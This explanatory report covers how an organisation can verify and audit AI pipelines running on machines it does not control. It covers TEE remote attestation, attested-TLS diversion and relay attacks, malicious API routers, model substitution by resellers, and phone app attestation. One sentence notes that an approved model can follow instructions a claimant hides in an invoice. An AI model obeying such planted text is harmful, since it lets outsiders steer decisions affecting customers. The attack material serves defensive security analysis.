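# Verifying and auditing AI systems that run partly on devices an organisation does not control

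## AI systems that run partly on other people's machines

A hybrid AI pipeline is an AI system that splits a task across machines controlled by different parties. A company might run a small language model on its employees' laptops and a larger one on rented servers, and reach a third through another firm's online service. One piece of work may pass through all three. The company is responsible for the result to its customers, and often to a regulator, yet it may own none of the machines involved. Verifying such a system means finding out from evidence what ran on those machines, and auditing it means being able to reconstruct this afterwards.

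An untrusted device is a machine whose owner or operator could change what runs on it without the organisation that relies on it being able to prevent this. The term refers to who controls the machine, not to whether they are honest, so it covers a conscientious employee's laptop and a server in someone else's well-run data centre.

Cost and privacy push companies towards splitting the work between devices and the cloud. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, points out that an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions in a loop, may search files and read email all day. If every step needs a paid call to the cloud, the agent costs more to run and sends out more private material. Running everything locally is rarely an option either. Phones lack the memory for the largest models, as Jacobs explains in *Apple's on-device AI dream is running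 into the hard limits*, and the models that do fit tend to be less accurate.

Figures on how common the practice is are imprecise. O'Donnell's *Enterprise AI shifts toward a balanced cloud, edge, and on-prem mix* reports a survey, commissioned by his consulting firm, of more than 1,000 IT decision-makers at medium and large organisations in ten US industries. More than 80% considered a hybrid architecture important, and nearly three-quarters were pursuing hybrid deployments or developing plans for them. Nearly 60% had put AI on edge devices (machines outside any data centre, such as laptops) or planned to. The last two figures combine firms that had already acted with firms that intended to, so they measure interest better than use. The public cloud still dominated the most common uses, such as writing text and code.

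### Three common arrangements

In the arrangement most familiar to consumers, a small model on the user's own device does part of a task and a large model in the cloud does the rest. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a version for Mac computers called hybrid compute on 1 September 2026. According to Nuñez's *Your files stay put* (2026), a cloud model breaks the task into pieces, keeps web research and heavy reasoning in the cloud, and hands any piece that involves private files to a smaller model on the Mac. Before data leave the machine, a classifier called the Privacy Gate scans them for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026) adds that the gate covers prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs. If it flags something, the user decides whether that portion runs locally or goes to the cloud. The local models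 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

This protects the user from the cloud. It gives less protection to an employer who has doubts about the user, because the gate runs on a Mac that the user may well administer. Business customers can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and audit a record of what leaves each device, but the audit is reliable only if the record is accurate.

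Apple has built a similar split into its operating systems, where the software chooses the route and the user mostly does not notice. Jacobs described the plan when it was still a press report, in which Siri would handle simple requests on the phone and send harder ones to servers, possibly Google's. Apple released the product as Siri AI on 14 September 2026, in English first. According to Engadget's *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*, Apple held it back in China and, on phones, tablets and watches, in the European Union. Apple lists five models behind its new features. Two run on the device, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The other three run on servers, and the most capable of them uses NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) in Google Cloud, so Apple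 now answers for computation in another company's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to keep complete control of the software there and says its devices will trust only software that it has cryptographically approved.

Some organisations cannot send their data out, usually because of regulation, sovereignty, latency or data volume, according to Google Cloud. They can instead run the model where the data is kept. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes a product that puts Google's Gemini models in the customer's own data centre. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* lists several Singaporean government agencies and the telecoms company KDDI among the customers who gave early feedback. Both sides have reason to worry, because the customer has a supplier's closed software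 in its building, and the supplier has put its most valuable asset, the model's weights, on hardware that someone else can physically open.

The remaining arrangement is rented or resold inference (running a model after its training). In the simple case, a company rents GPUs or buys answers from a firm that hosts open-weight models itself. Often, though, requests pass through another party on the way to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the API router, a service that offers many providers' models at one address. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another.) The router checks who the caller is, picks an account with the real provider from a pool, adds that account's credentials, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage for billing. To do this, it must hold the whole exchange in plain text.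 *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) puts downloads of one popular router template at 1.25 million.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a day

For example, an insurer might handle 10,000 claims a day. A customer reports a burst pipe and sends in a form and a plumber's invoice. An employee opens the claim on their own laptop, where a small open-weight model removes the personal data and summarises the rest. A larger open-weight model on another company's GPUs uses the summary to estimate the payout. The summary and estimate then go to a commercial model, whose weights the insurer never sees, to write the letter to the customer. The insurer's own server stores the decision.

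| Stage | Who controls the machine | What the model does | Does the insurer have the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop stage | The employee | Removes personal data, summarises the claim | Yes |
| Rented-server stage | The GPU company | Estimates the payout | Yes |
| Closed-API stage | The model's provider | Writes the letter | No |

That makes at least 30,000 model runs a day, all on machines the insurer does not control. Checking the claims by hand is impractical because, at five minutes each, it would take about a hundred people working full time.

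Existing software can do part of the laptop stage. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, a model of about 600 million parameters, labels nine categories of personal data in text, such as names, account numbers and private addresses. OpenAI has released a comparable model called Privacy Filter. Both only label text, so the insurer would need a generative model for the summary. Such detectors also make mistakes. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) presents one and warns that it can still miss identifiers and should be one part of a larger privacy system. The laptop stage can therefore fail even when an honest employee's machine runs exactly the approved software, so evidence that the approved model ran does not show that it caught every name.

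### What the insurer wants to know

For each claim the insurer has four aims. It wants to know that:

- the right model ran, with the right settings
- nobody altered the run, from the input to the output
- nobody read the data without permission
- the record is complete

Recent cases show how these questions can have different answers, so they can't be reduced to whether the system is secure.

Some resellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They sent test questions to 24 endpoints (each one model at one reseller) from three such services and compared the style of the answers with a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the check. At two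 resellers, "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4, a far smaller open-weight model. On endpoints the researchers had built themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and passed 5% of substitutions, and they say that a match supports substitution but does not prove it. The three services were also popular grey-market sellers, which a careful insurer would avoid.

Verification has to cover a model's settings as well as its identity. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the fingerprint test identified the right model at all three. They could not establish the cause, but changed settings are one possibility. An insurer that checked only the model's name would have missed the difference in scores.

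A run can also go wrong if the right model's answer is altered on its way back. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 API routers, 28 paid and 400 free, and found nine inserting malicious code into responses. In each case, the genuine model may well have answered properly before the router changed its response. At the insurer's rented-server stage, the equivalent would be a payout of 4,000 that arrives as 400. Two routers used triggers to evade detection, so a few clean test calls are weak evidence that a router is safe.

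In the same experiment, 17 routers used Amazon cloud credentials that Liu and colleagues had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key had passed through it. Theft like this need not change the answer. A claimant's summary could come back with a correct estimate while somebody keeps a copy. That makes theft the hardest of the four failures to detect from outside, since a substituted model or an altered answer leaves traces in the output. The researchers could count the 17 only because someone used the bait. A router that only stored what it received would have gone undetected, so more than 17 may have been stealing data.

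Microsoft provides an example of an incomplete record, with no reseller involved. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a researcher at the security company noticed on 4 July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the audit log reflecting it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that a user could get Copilot to draw on a file without the log entry recording the file's name. Microsoft fixed the fault but, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), did not notify customers, who had no reason to suspect that their logs were incomplete. Even if the assistant was the right one and its answers were accurate, an auditor could not have told from those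 logs who had seen which files.

### Three attackers

Whether a safeguard works depends on which attackers it has to stop. Three kinds matter here, and they differ in their control over the machine.

The weakest attacker controls only ordinary software, such as a malicious program that the employee installed by accident and that runs with the employee's permissions. The program can read the burst-pipe claim before the model removes the customer's name, and it can replace the model file if the employee can write to its folder. It cannot change the operating system without first finding a flaw in it.

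Someone who administers the machine has no such limit. An administrator controls the operating system or, on a shared server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several customers. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can read the memory of any running program, swap the model, delete lines from a log and alter the tools that would reveal these changes. The employee administers the laptop, and the GPU company's engineers administer the rented server. An intruder who steals an engineer's password has the same power. The operator of an API router also has this power, over a machine the insurer may not know exists.

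An attacker with physical custody of a machine can open it, attach instruments to the wiring between processor and memory, replace parts, and take as long as the job needs. The risk begins before a server is installed, because the people who build and deliver it also have custody of it. To guard against tampering in the supply chain, Apple keeps a ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware it uses. Apple can add entries to the ledger but cannot remove them unnoticed.

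One person may be able to run programs on a machine, administer it and physically open it, as the insurer's employee can with a laptop at home. A defence against malicious software on the laptop therefore does not protect against a dishonest employee. A GPU company tends to divide these powers among its staff. An engineer with the passwords may never enter the building, and a technician who replaces faulty parts may have no passwords.

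### The basic terms

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts. A 600-million-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter fills about 1.2 gigabytes, while its hash fills 32 bytes, so the insurer can compare the hash of the laptop's model file with that of its approved copy instead of transferring the file. On an untrusted device, a matching hash is only weak evidence of which model is running, because an administrator can compute the hash of the approved file and then run a different one.

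A digital signature shows which key signed a message and that the message has not changed since. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute the signature from the message (in practice, from its hash), and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if someone alters the message, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key as long as the signature scheme remains unbroken. A valid signature does not show that the message is true or that the key's owner signed it, since someone who stole the key could also have signed it.

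The checker also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given party. The key that signed it may have its own certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends at a root key the checker already trusts. Web browsers use these chains to check that a bank's website is real. Similarly, a chip maker's root key can certify a key for a product line, which in turn certifies a key inside each processor. Every private key in the chain must stay secret, because anyone who steals one near the top can certify fake keys.

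A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that the machine's own operating system cannot read or change what runs inside it. Some processors can isolate an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and certain NVIDIA GPUs have a matching protected mode. If the insurer's payout model ran in a TEE on the rented server, the TEE should keep the GPU company's engineers from reading the claim summaries, though they could still switch the server off. The insurer would need to check remotely that the TEE was genuine and had the right program in it, which is the purpose of remote attestation.

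The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Different claims about the same machine can have different trusted computing bases. If the claim is that nobody at the GPU company read the summaries, the trusted computing base on an ordinary server includes the processor, the firmware (low-level software built into the components), the hypervisor, the operating system and the program that runs the model. A TEE is meant to remove the hypervisor and the server's own operating system from that list, so fewer failures could break the claim.

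Apple is more cautious in Google's data centres. It uses TEEs there but does not rely on them alone to stop attackers with privileged access, including those who use side channels (indirect signs, such as timing, that can reveal a secret). It counts everything from the firmware through both operating systems to the application as part of the trusted computing base, and it allows nobody privileged access to any of it while it runs.

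## How remote attestation works and what it proves

In remote attestation, the insurer's rented server sends signed measurements, which are hashes of the software and settings it has loaded. A verifier compares them with approved values, and if they match, the claim summary is sent.

RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023, names the parties in remote attestation. The attester, here a virtual machine on the GPU company's server and the chips beneath it, gives evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party, here the insurer's own server, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to forward the burst-pipe summary or hold it back. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches to the verifier for the key that signs the evidence, and a reference value provider gives the verifier the approved hashes.

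One organisation can play several of these roles. The insurer might run the verifier itself or use a service such as Intel Trust Authority. It should not leave verification to the GPU company, because the company would then be checking itself.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives a verdict. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes this route. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any client that asks. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for running language models on protected cloud servers, works this way. The passport model takes less work because one result serves many requests, but each client then relies on a check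 that may be several minutes old.

### From start-up to decision

Suppose the rented server has an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for putting a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Measurement begins as soon as the virtual machine starts. The hypervisor loads the first software into memory, and the TDX module, Intel firmware that separates the virtual machine from the hypervisor, hashes it on the way in. After that, each stage of the start-up hashes the next before handing control to it, so the virtual firmware hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system) before starting it. These later hashes go into registers that software can extend but cannot overwrite. Extending a register R with a new hash h means computing

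R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ h)

where ‖ joins two strings end to end and SHA-384 is a longer relative of SHA-256. The result depends on every hash so far and on their order. Someone who starts a modified kernel cannot bring the register back to its approved value afterwards, since that would mean finding an input that gives a chosen SHA-384 output.

When the insurer wants to use the server, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Without one, the GPU company could save a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, show this replay attack working against schemes in which the server prepares its evidence before the connection begins.

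Software inside the virtual machine puts the nonce into a free field and requests a report from the TDX module. The quoting enclave, a small protected program on the same server but outside the virtual machine, then signs the report with the attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

The verifier follows the certificate chain from the attestation key, through a key belonging to that processor, to Intel's root key. If every signature is valid and Intel has not revoked any of the certificates, the quote came from a genuine Intel chip, or from someone who has stolen an attestation key.

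A genuine chip can run any software, so the verifier also compares the measurements with approved values. The insurer can compute most of the approved values itself if it builds the virtual machine's software and hashes the result. If the GPU company supplies the virtual firmware, though, the insurer needs the source code to know what the firmware's hash represents.

Finally, the verifier applies a policy, and the relying party can add its own. Setting a policy takes some judgement, because not every machine is a clear pass or fail. *OpenPcc*'s client, for example, accepts processors that Intel's service labels "OutOfDate", which means they lack security fixes Intel has already published. An insurer that refused such processors would be safer, but it would lose its payout server whenever the GPU company was slow to install an update.

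### The fields of a TDX report

A TDX report is a fixed layout of short fields. These are the ones that matter most to a verifier:

| Field | Size | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Version numbers of the TDX firmware, which help show whether security fixes are missing |
| MRSEAM | 48 bytes | Hash of the TDX module |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 bytes | Settings of the virtual machine, including whether debug mode is on, which would let the host read its memory |
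| MRTD | 48 bytes | Hash of what the virtual machine contained at launch, usually its firmware |
| RTMR0 | 48 bytes | Configuration of the virtual hardware and firmware |
| RTMR1 | 48 bytes | The program that loads the operating system, and the kernel |
| RTMR2 | 48 bytes | The kernel's start-up options and first files |
| RTMR3 | 48 bytes | Free for software in the virtual machine to extend, for instance with the hash of a model |
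| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Any value the software chooses, typically derived from the nonce and a public key |

The virtual firmware's convention determines what the four RTMR registers contain. MRTD usually covers only that firmware, so a verifier that checked only MRTD would accept approved firmware that then started a modified kernel. *OpenPcc*'s security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, kernel and application, but MRTD is the only virtual machine measurement named in its description of the client's actual checks. An insurer that adopted the design would want to include the RTMR values in its verification policy as well.

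REPORTDATA ties the report to the channel that will carry the claim. An *OpenPcc* server creates a key pair when it starts and keeps the private key inside the virtual machine. REPORTDATA then holds the SHA-512 hash of the verifier's nonce concatenated with the server's public key. The client recomputes this hash from the public key it received and encrypts the prompt with that key only if the hashes match. Without this check, an attacker in the middle could forward a genuine report with their own public key, and the insurer would encrypt the claim with a key that lets the attacker read it.

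### Why an AI server needs two reports

The GPU does most of the work of running a large model, and its memory holds the weights, prompt and intermediate results most of the time. A TDX quote covers only the virtual machine, so a server could send a valid quote while its GPU was in ordinary mode. The claim summary would then leave protected memory as soon as the model started processing it.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can therefore produce evidence too. In the procedure Schambach and colleagues describe, software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a report containing the nonce and its own measurements. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key that it generated at start-up, and an identity key built into the device certifies that key. The verifier follows the certificate chain to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has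 been revoked. It then reads the GPU's driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's list of expected measurements for those versions, and compares each one with the report. The insurer could compute the expected measurements for its own virtual machine but not for the GPU, so it depends on NVIDIA for both those measurements and the signature.

The processor's TEE and the GPU also agree on a secret key and encrypt all data that passes between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on servers with several GPUs, data passing between the GPUs is also encrypted, and that a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified.

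The two reports are signed with different companies' keys, so something has to join them. In *OpenPcc*, software in the virtual machine collects both and sends them together to Intel Trust Authority, which checks them and returns one signed token confirming that the virtual machine and the GPU both passed. But the evidence that this GPU is attached to this virtual machine still depends on the software that collected the reports, because a malicious program could submit a report from another GPU. The verifier can rule that out only if the TDX measurements show that the approved program collected the reports.

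This works for one processor and one GPU. The insurer's payout model may need more hardware than that, and *OpenPcc* leaves open how the evidence should describe a model spread over several machines. NVIDIA has a method for attesting all the GPUs in one system and the switches that connect them, but it does not cover GPUs from other makers.

### What attestation costs

*OpenPcc* measured the delay on a server with one NVIDIA H100 GPU running Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. A complete attestation of processor and GPU took 2,032 milliseconds, or 3,305 the first time. Collecting the evidence and calling the Intel and NVIDIA services accounted for almost all of it, while the client's own checks took 1.53 milliseconds. A server need not repeat the procedure for every request, so the average cost falls quickly. With n requests per attestation, each one costs about

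2,032/n + 1.53 milliseconds

which comes to 22 milliseconds at 100 requests and 3.6 at 1,000.

The prototype reuses each attestation token for five minutes. In the tests, a single stream of output ran at 88 text tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If each payout estimate took 128 text tokens and the server handled one estimate at a time, 10,000 claims would take about four hours. That would require about 50 attestations and under two minutes of waiting in the whole day, so the insurer has little financial reason to attest less often.

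Schambach and colleagues report a shorter time, 1.16 seconds on average over 100 attempts, but they tested under easier conditions. The verifier ran on the same physical server as the attester, with Intel's certificates already stored there. Intel's library could not verify their pre-production processor, so they skipped checking the quote's signature. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise. *OpenPcc*'s two seconds are closer to what a customer would see.

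Running the model in protected mode may add the larger overhead, but the two studies' measurements differ. Compared with the same service on unprotected hardware, *OpenPcc* took a median of 6.73% longer to produce the first token, and its later output was a median of 3.78% slower. The largest increase in time to first token was 28.9%, for a single very short prompt. Schambach and colleagues tested a similar 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the newer H200 GPU and found throughput overheads of 35.0% to 62.8%.

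The results probably differ partly because the teams used different baselines. *OpenPcc*'s unprotected baseline already includes delays from a gateway and message handling, so the added slowdown from protection looks smaller. Schambach and colleagues used a heavily optimised engine with little other delay, so the slowdown is more visible. They trace the overhead to encryption and extra copying whenever data move between processor and GPU, and it tended to shrink as the server handled more requests together. A payout estimate can usually wait a few seconds, so the insurer could group its claims and have less overhead than a chat service would.

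### What a valid report proves

If the joint evidence passes every check, the insurer can conclude that a genuine Intel processor with a known firmware version was hosting a virtual machine when the verifier issued its nonce. It can also conclude that the virtual machine had started from software with the approved hashes, that its debug mode was off, and that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with the expected firmware was in its protected mode.

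Even this depends on the chip makers, whose signing keys must stay secret and whose isolation must work. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent of TDX, describes the arrangement as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. It helps if that party does not also run the service. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple because, in its own data centres, Apple both operates the service and certifies the hardware. The insurer's position is better, since Intel and NVIDIA vouch for a machine that neither of them runs.

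The insurer still doesn't know whether the software is any good. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe its behaviour, and Asad and colleagues point out that a virtual machine with a backdoor will still produce an accurate report. Somebody therefore has to inspect the code behind the approved hash.

The report also contains little information about what happened after start-up. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, defines the aim of attestation as verifying the workload's initial state and authenticating the hardware. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a program that starts and stops software across a group of machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to enter a running confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges, without changing the start-up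 measurements. *OpenPcc* deals with this by removing every login route from the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues instead hash the running AI program and release secrets to it only if it passes this check, which added about 15 milliseconds to each attestation.

An AI system's weights matter as much as its code, so checking that the operating system is approved is not enough. The server normally loads the weights from disk after start-up, and none of the checks that *OpenPcc* lists for its client mentions them. The insurer could therefore tell from a valid report that the approved program was running, but not which model it had loaded. The insurer can close this gap by writing the weights' hash into the program, which then refuses any other file, or by having the program add the hash to RTMR3.

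A valid report also does not show that the answer is right. The approved model can misread an invoice, just as the approved model on the laptop can miss a name. It can also follow instructions that a claimant has hidden in the invoice, an attack that *OpenPcc* explicitly excludes from its scope.

### A valid report from the wrong machine

The fields in the table do not include a name, an owner or an address. This omission made possible an attack that researchers published in 2026.

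The attack concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, a short exchange of messages in which the two computers agree on encryption keys and the server presents a certificate for its name. Attested TLS adds attestation to the handshake. Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal at the IETF do this by sending the attestation evidence in place of the certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed these protocols formally in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* and found that the client no longer verifies the server's identity.

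Suppose the insurer's payout software is open source and an attacker runs the same version on their own TDX server. The attacker redirects the insurer's network traffic to that server. The insurer asks for evidence and gets a fresh, correctly signed report with all the approved hashes. It believes it has reached the server it rents, but it is connected to the one in the attacker's building. Sardar and colleagues call this a diversion attack.

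The attacker's TEE should still keep the attacker out, so diversion does harm only if the attacker has broken into that machine. Sardar and colleagues stress that a single compromised TEE anywhere in the world could then be used against every attested TLS connection. Under the assumptions of *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, diversion is a threat only when it leads to a machine open to physical attack. That is still a realistic danger, because an attacker who chooses the destination can choose a machine that they own. *OpenPcc* does not use attested TLS, but its client would have the same problem, since none of its checks covers who operates the server.

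A related attack, the relay, keeps the genuine server involved. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes it in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. The attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the genuine server uses for TLS. After that:

1. The insurer tries to connect to the payout server but reaches the attacker, who sets up encryption keys with the insurer.
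2. The attacker forwards the insurer's nonce to the genuine server and gets back valid evidence that contains the server's public key.
3. The attacker passes the evidence on and uses the stolen private key to sign the handshake.
4. The insurer sees fresh evidence and a signature that matches it, and sends the claim to the attacker.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) adds that the attacker can have the genuine service produce the answer, so the answer shows no more sign of the theft than if a router had copied the traffic.

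Extracting the private key is difficult. The routes NVD lists are physical access to the server, side channels and attacks on the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, adds easier ones, such as a bug in the server's code or a set-up in which another party supplied the key. He rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematically for attacks on protocols, to model seven ways of tying the evidence to a connection during the handshake. All seven failed. TLS 1.3, the current version, derives the keys for the actual data from everything in the handshake up to the server's final message. The server has to send its evidence before that message, so the evidence cannot be tied to keys that do not yet exist. Attestation after the handshake avoids the problem, because both sides then have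 the keys. The server can also show its usual certificate first, which guards against diversion. *Application Layer Attestation* (2025) sets out a protocol of this kind. Sardar knows of no attack on it, though he is one of its backers.

The database entry covers only Cocos AI, but the same design was in wider use. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists its own software, Meta's Private Processing, Contrast (a product of the German company Edgeless Systems) and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Meta's system processes WhatsApp messages, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, give the position on 26 November 2026:

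| Software | What its makers had done |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Moved to attestation after the handshake in version 0.9.0 |
| Privasys, two TLS libraries | Retired the old code and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration | Retired it in July |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Still vulnerable, with an optional workaround that relies on Edgeless to identify the right hardware |
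| Meta Private Processing | Still vulnerable |

These are the judgements of the people who found the flaws, and their document is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. It also counts 20 published entries in the flaw database, but some concern parts of the products other than attested TLS, such as key storage. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* fairly objects to the headlines that followed. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, leaving the hardware and remote attestation intact. That is right about the relay, but diversion also shows a limit of attestation itself, because even a genuine report does not identify who runs the machine.

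The IETF has a working group on the problem. Its charter, in IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that ties evidence to the individual TLS connection and keeps the server's normal authentication. Researchers are to analyse the protocol formally while the group writes it. Slides from the IETF (2026) show that in March 2026, backers of attestation after the handshake asked the group to adopt their draft. By September the group had adopted only a document on use cases, according to the IETF's list of the group's drafts. The proposals for attestation during and after the handshake were both still individual submissions.

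Until there is a standard, the insurer has to ask its supplier how the connection works. The software should check both the server's certificate and its evidence, and tie the evidence to the connection's keys after the handshake. For systems that still attest during the handshake, NVD recommends up-to-date firmware, strict policies on every field of the report and, where possible, certificates on both sides. It warns that these measures reduce the risk but do not remove it.

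## Protected execution on phones, laptops and embedded devices

The insurer can get evidence from its rented server that was signed inside a protected part of the processor. It cannot get this evidence from the employee's laptop, because Intel built TDX for servers. For a laptop or phone, it can usually get a signed statement from the maker of the device or its operating system, mostly about the app.

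Suppose some employees handle claims on a phone, using an app with a small built-in model that does the work of the laptop stage. Before using a summary, the insurer would want to know that its own app sent it, that nobody had tampered with the phone, and that the approved model produced the summary.

### Google's Play Integrity

Play Integrity is a Google service that gives an app's developer a verdict on the app and the phone it runs on. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the account verdict indicates whether the user installed or paid for the app on Google Play, the app verdict indicates whether the app is the unmodified program that Google Play recognises, and the device verdict indicates whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device. Developers can also ask for a stricter grade, called strong integrity, which takes recent security updates into account.

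On Android 13 and later, every Play Integrity verdict requires evidence from the phone's hardware, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. That evidence depends on a key that Google places in the phone's protected key storage. Google switched all apps to these rules in May 2025. According to Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*, strong integrity now also requires a security update released within the last year, and Google Play must have installed or updated any app that calls the service. An insurer that distributes its claims app only outside Google Play would not meet this last requirement.

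Germany's interior ministry (BMI) gives an example policy that uses these verdicts for a government identity wallet. The wallet's server checks that Google Play recognises the app, that the app carries the right signing key, and that its version is recent enough. It also requires strong integrity from phones running Android 13 or higher, but accepts the ordinary device verdict from phones running Android 9 to 12. The rule is looser for older phones, presumably because a stricter one would exclude citizens who own them. An insurer that issues its employees' phones could require strong integrity on all of them.

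In the terms of RFC 9334, Google is both endorser and verifier here. The insurer gets a conclusion and has to accept Google's judgement of which phones are trustworthy. That judgement also counts against some harmless phones. Android Authority warned that some apps might stop working for people who root their phones (give themselves administrator rights) or install a different version of Android. The same article quotes a Google manager as saying that apps using Play Integrity see over 80% less unauthorised use than other apps. Developers who adopt the service may well take other precautions too, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference the service causes.

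The app verdict covers the program that Google Play distributed. If the insurer includes its model in that program, the verdict also indirectly covers the model file. If the app downloads the model later, which is more likely for a file of about a gigabyte, the insurer's own code has to check the file's hash. The verdict contains nothing about the summary in either case.

### Apple's App Attest

App Attest, Apple's equivalent, uses a key that belongs to one copy of an app. According to Apple's *DCAppAttestService*, the app creates the key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's devices, and asks Apple to certify it. The app can then use the key to sign any request it sends. Apple calls this signature an assertion.

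The insurer's server sends a challenge, which serves the same purpose as the nonce in the previous section. It then verifies Apple's certification and extracts the public key, which it can use to check later assertions, as Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes. Each assertion carries a counter, so the server can reject a copy of an old one. If the insurer required an assertion with every claim summary, it would know that whoever sent the summary could use a key Apple had certified for the insurer's app.

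The weak point is the operating system. Apple promises that a modified app cannot create valid assertions on a "genuine, unmodified Apple device", but that promise does not cover a device whose operating system has been modified. Apple's *DeviceCheck* states that App Attest cannot definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system, and advises developers to treat the result as one input to a wider risk assessment. An employee who had broken into the phone's operating system might therefore send the insurer a valid assertion for a summary the model never wrote.

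Apple's 2026 developer session on App Attest describes a fraud metric, an approximate count of the different certified keys on a device over 30 days. A high count would expose a compromised phone that signs requests for many fake apps running elsewhere. An employee who falsifies only their own claims needs just one key, so the metric would not expose them.

Apple's procedure is also hard to examine from outside. *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, a question on Apple's developer forum, points out that the documentation did not explain how Apple checks that a certification request comes from a real device. If Apple relied only on a list of serial numbers, an attacker who had such a list could forge requests. The insurer cannot rule this out and has to trust Apple.

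### Android key attestation

An Android app can also get evidence directly from the phone's hardware. It creates a key in the Android Keystore, the system's protected key storage, and supplies a challenge from the insurer's server. The phone returns a certificate chain for the new key, and the server can check the chain without asking Google for a verdict. The chain shows that the key is in the phone's hardware and provides evidence that the phone started approved software. BMI notes that this method could support versions of Android that lack Google's services.

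The check on the key matters because hardware protection is optional on Android. Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2025) explain in *KeyDroid* that the Keystore falls back to ordinary software, without raising an error, when a phone has no suitable hardware. A remote server that skips attestation cannot tell whether hardware protects the key.

Few Android apps request key attestation. Blessing and colleagues analysed the code of 486,234 free Android apps with at least 10,000 downloads each. At most 25.15% used the Keystore. The researchers found 2,724 calls that requested attestation, or 0.98% of the keys created. The share was higher than in January 2021, when a scan found only five apps using attestation among 112,886. These figures probably understate the use of hardware evidence, because an app that relies on Play Integrity benefits from key attestation without calling it. But the researchers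 analysed the code without running it, so some of the calls may never happen.

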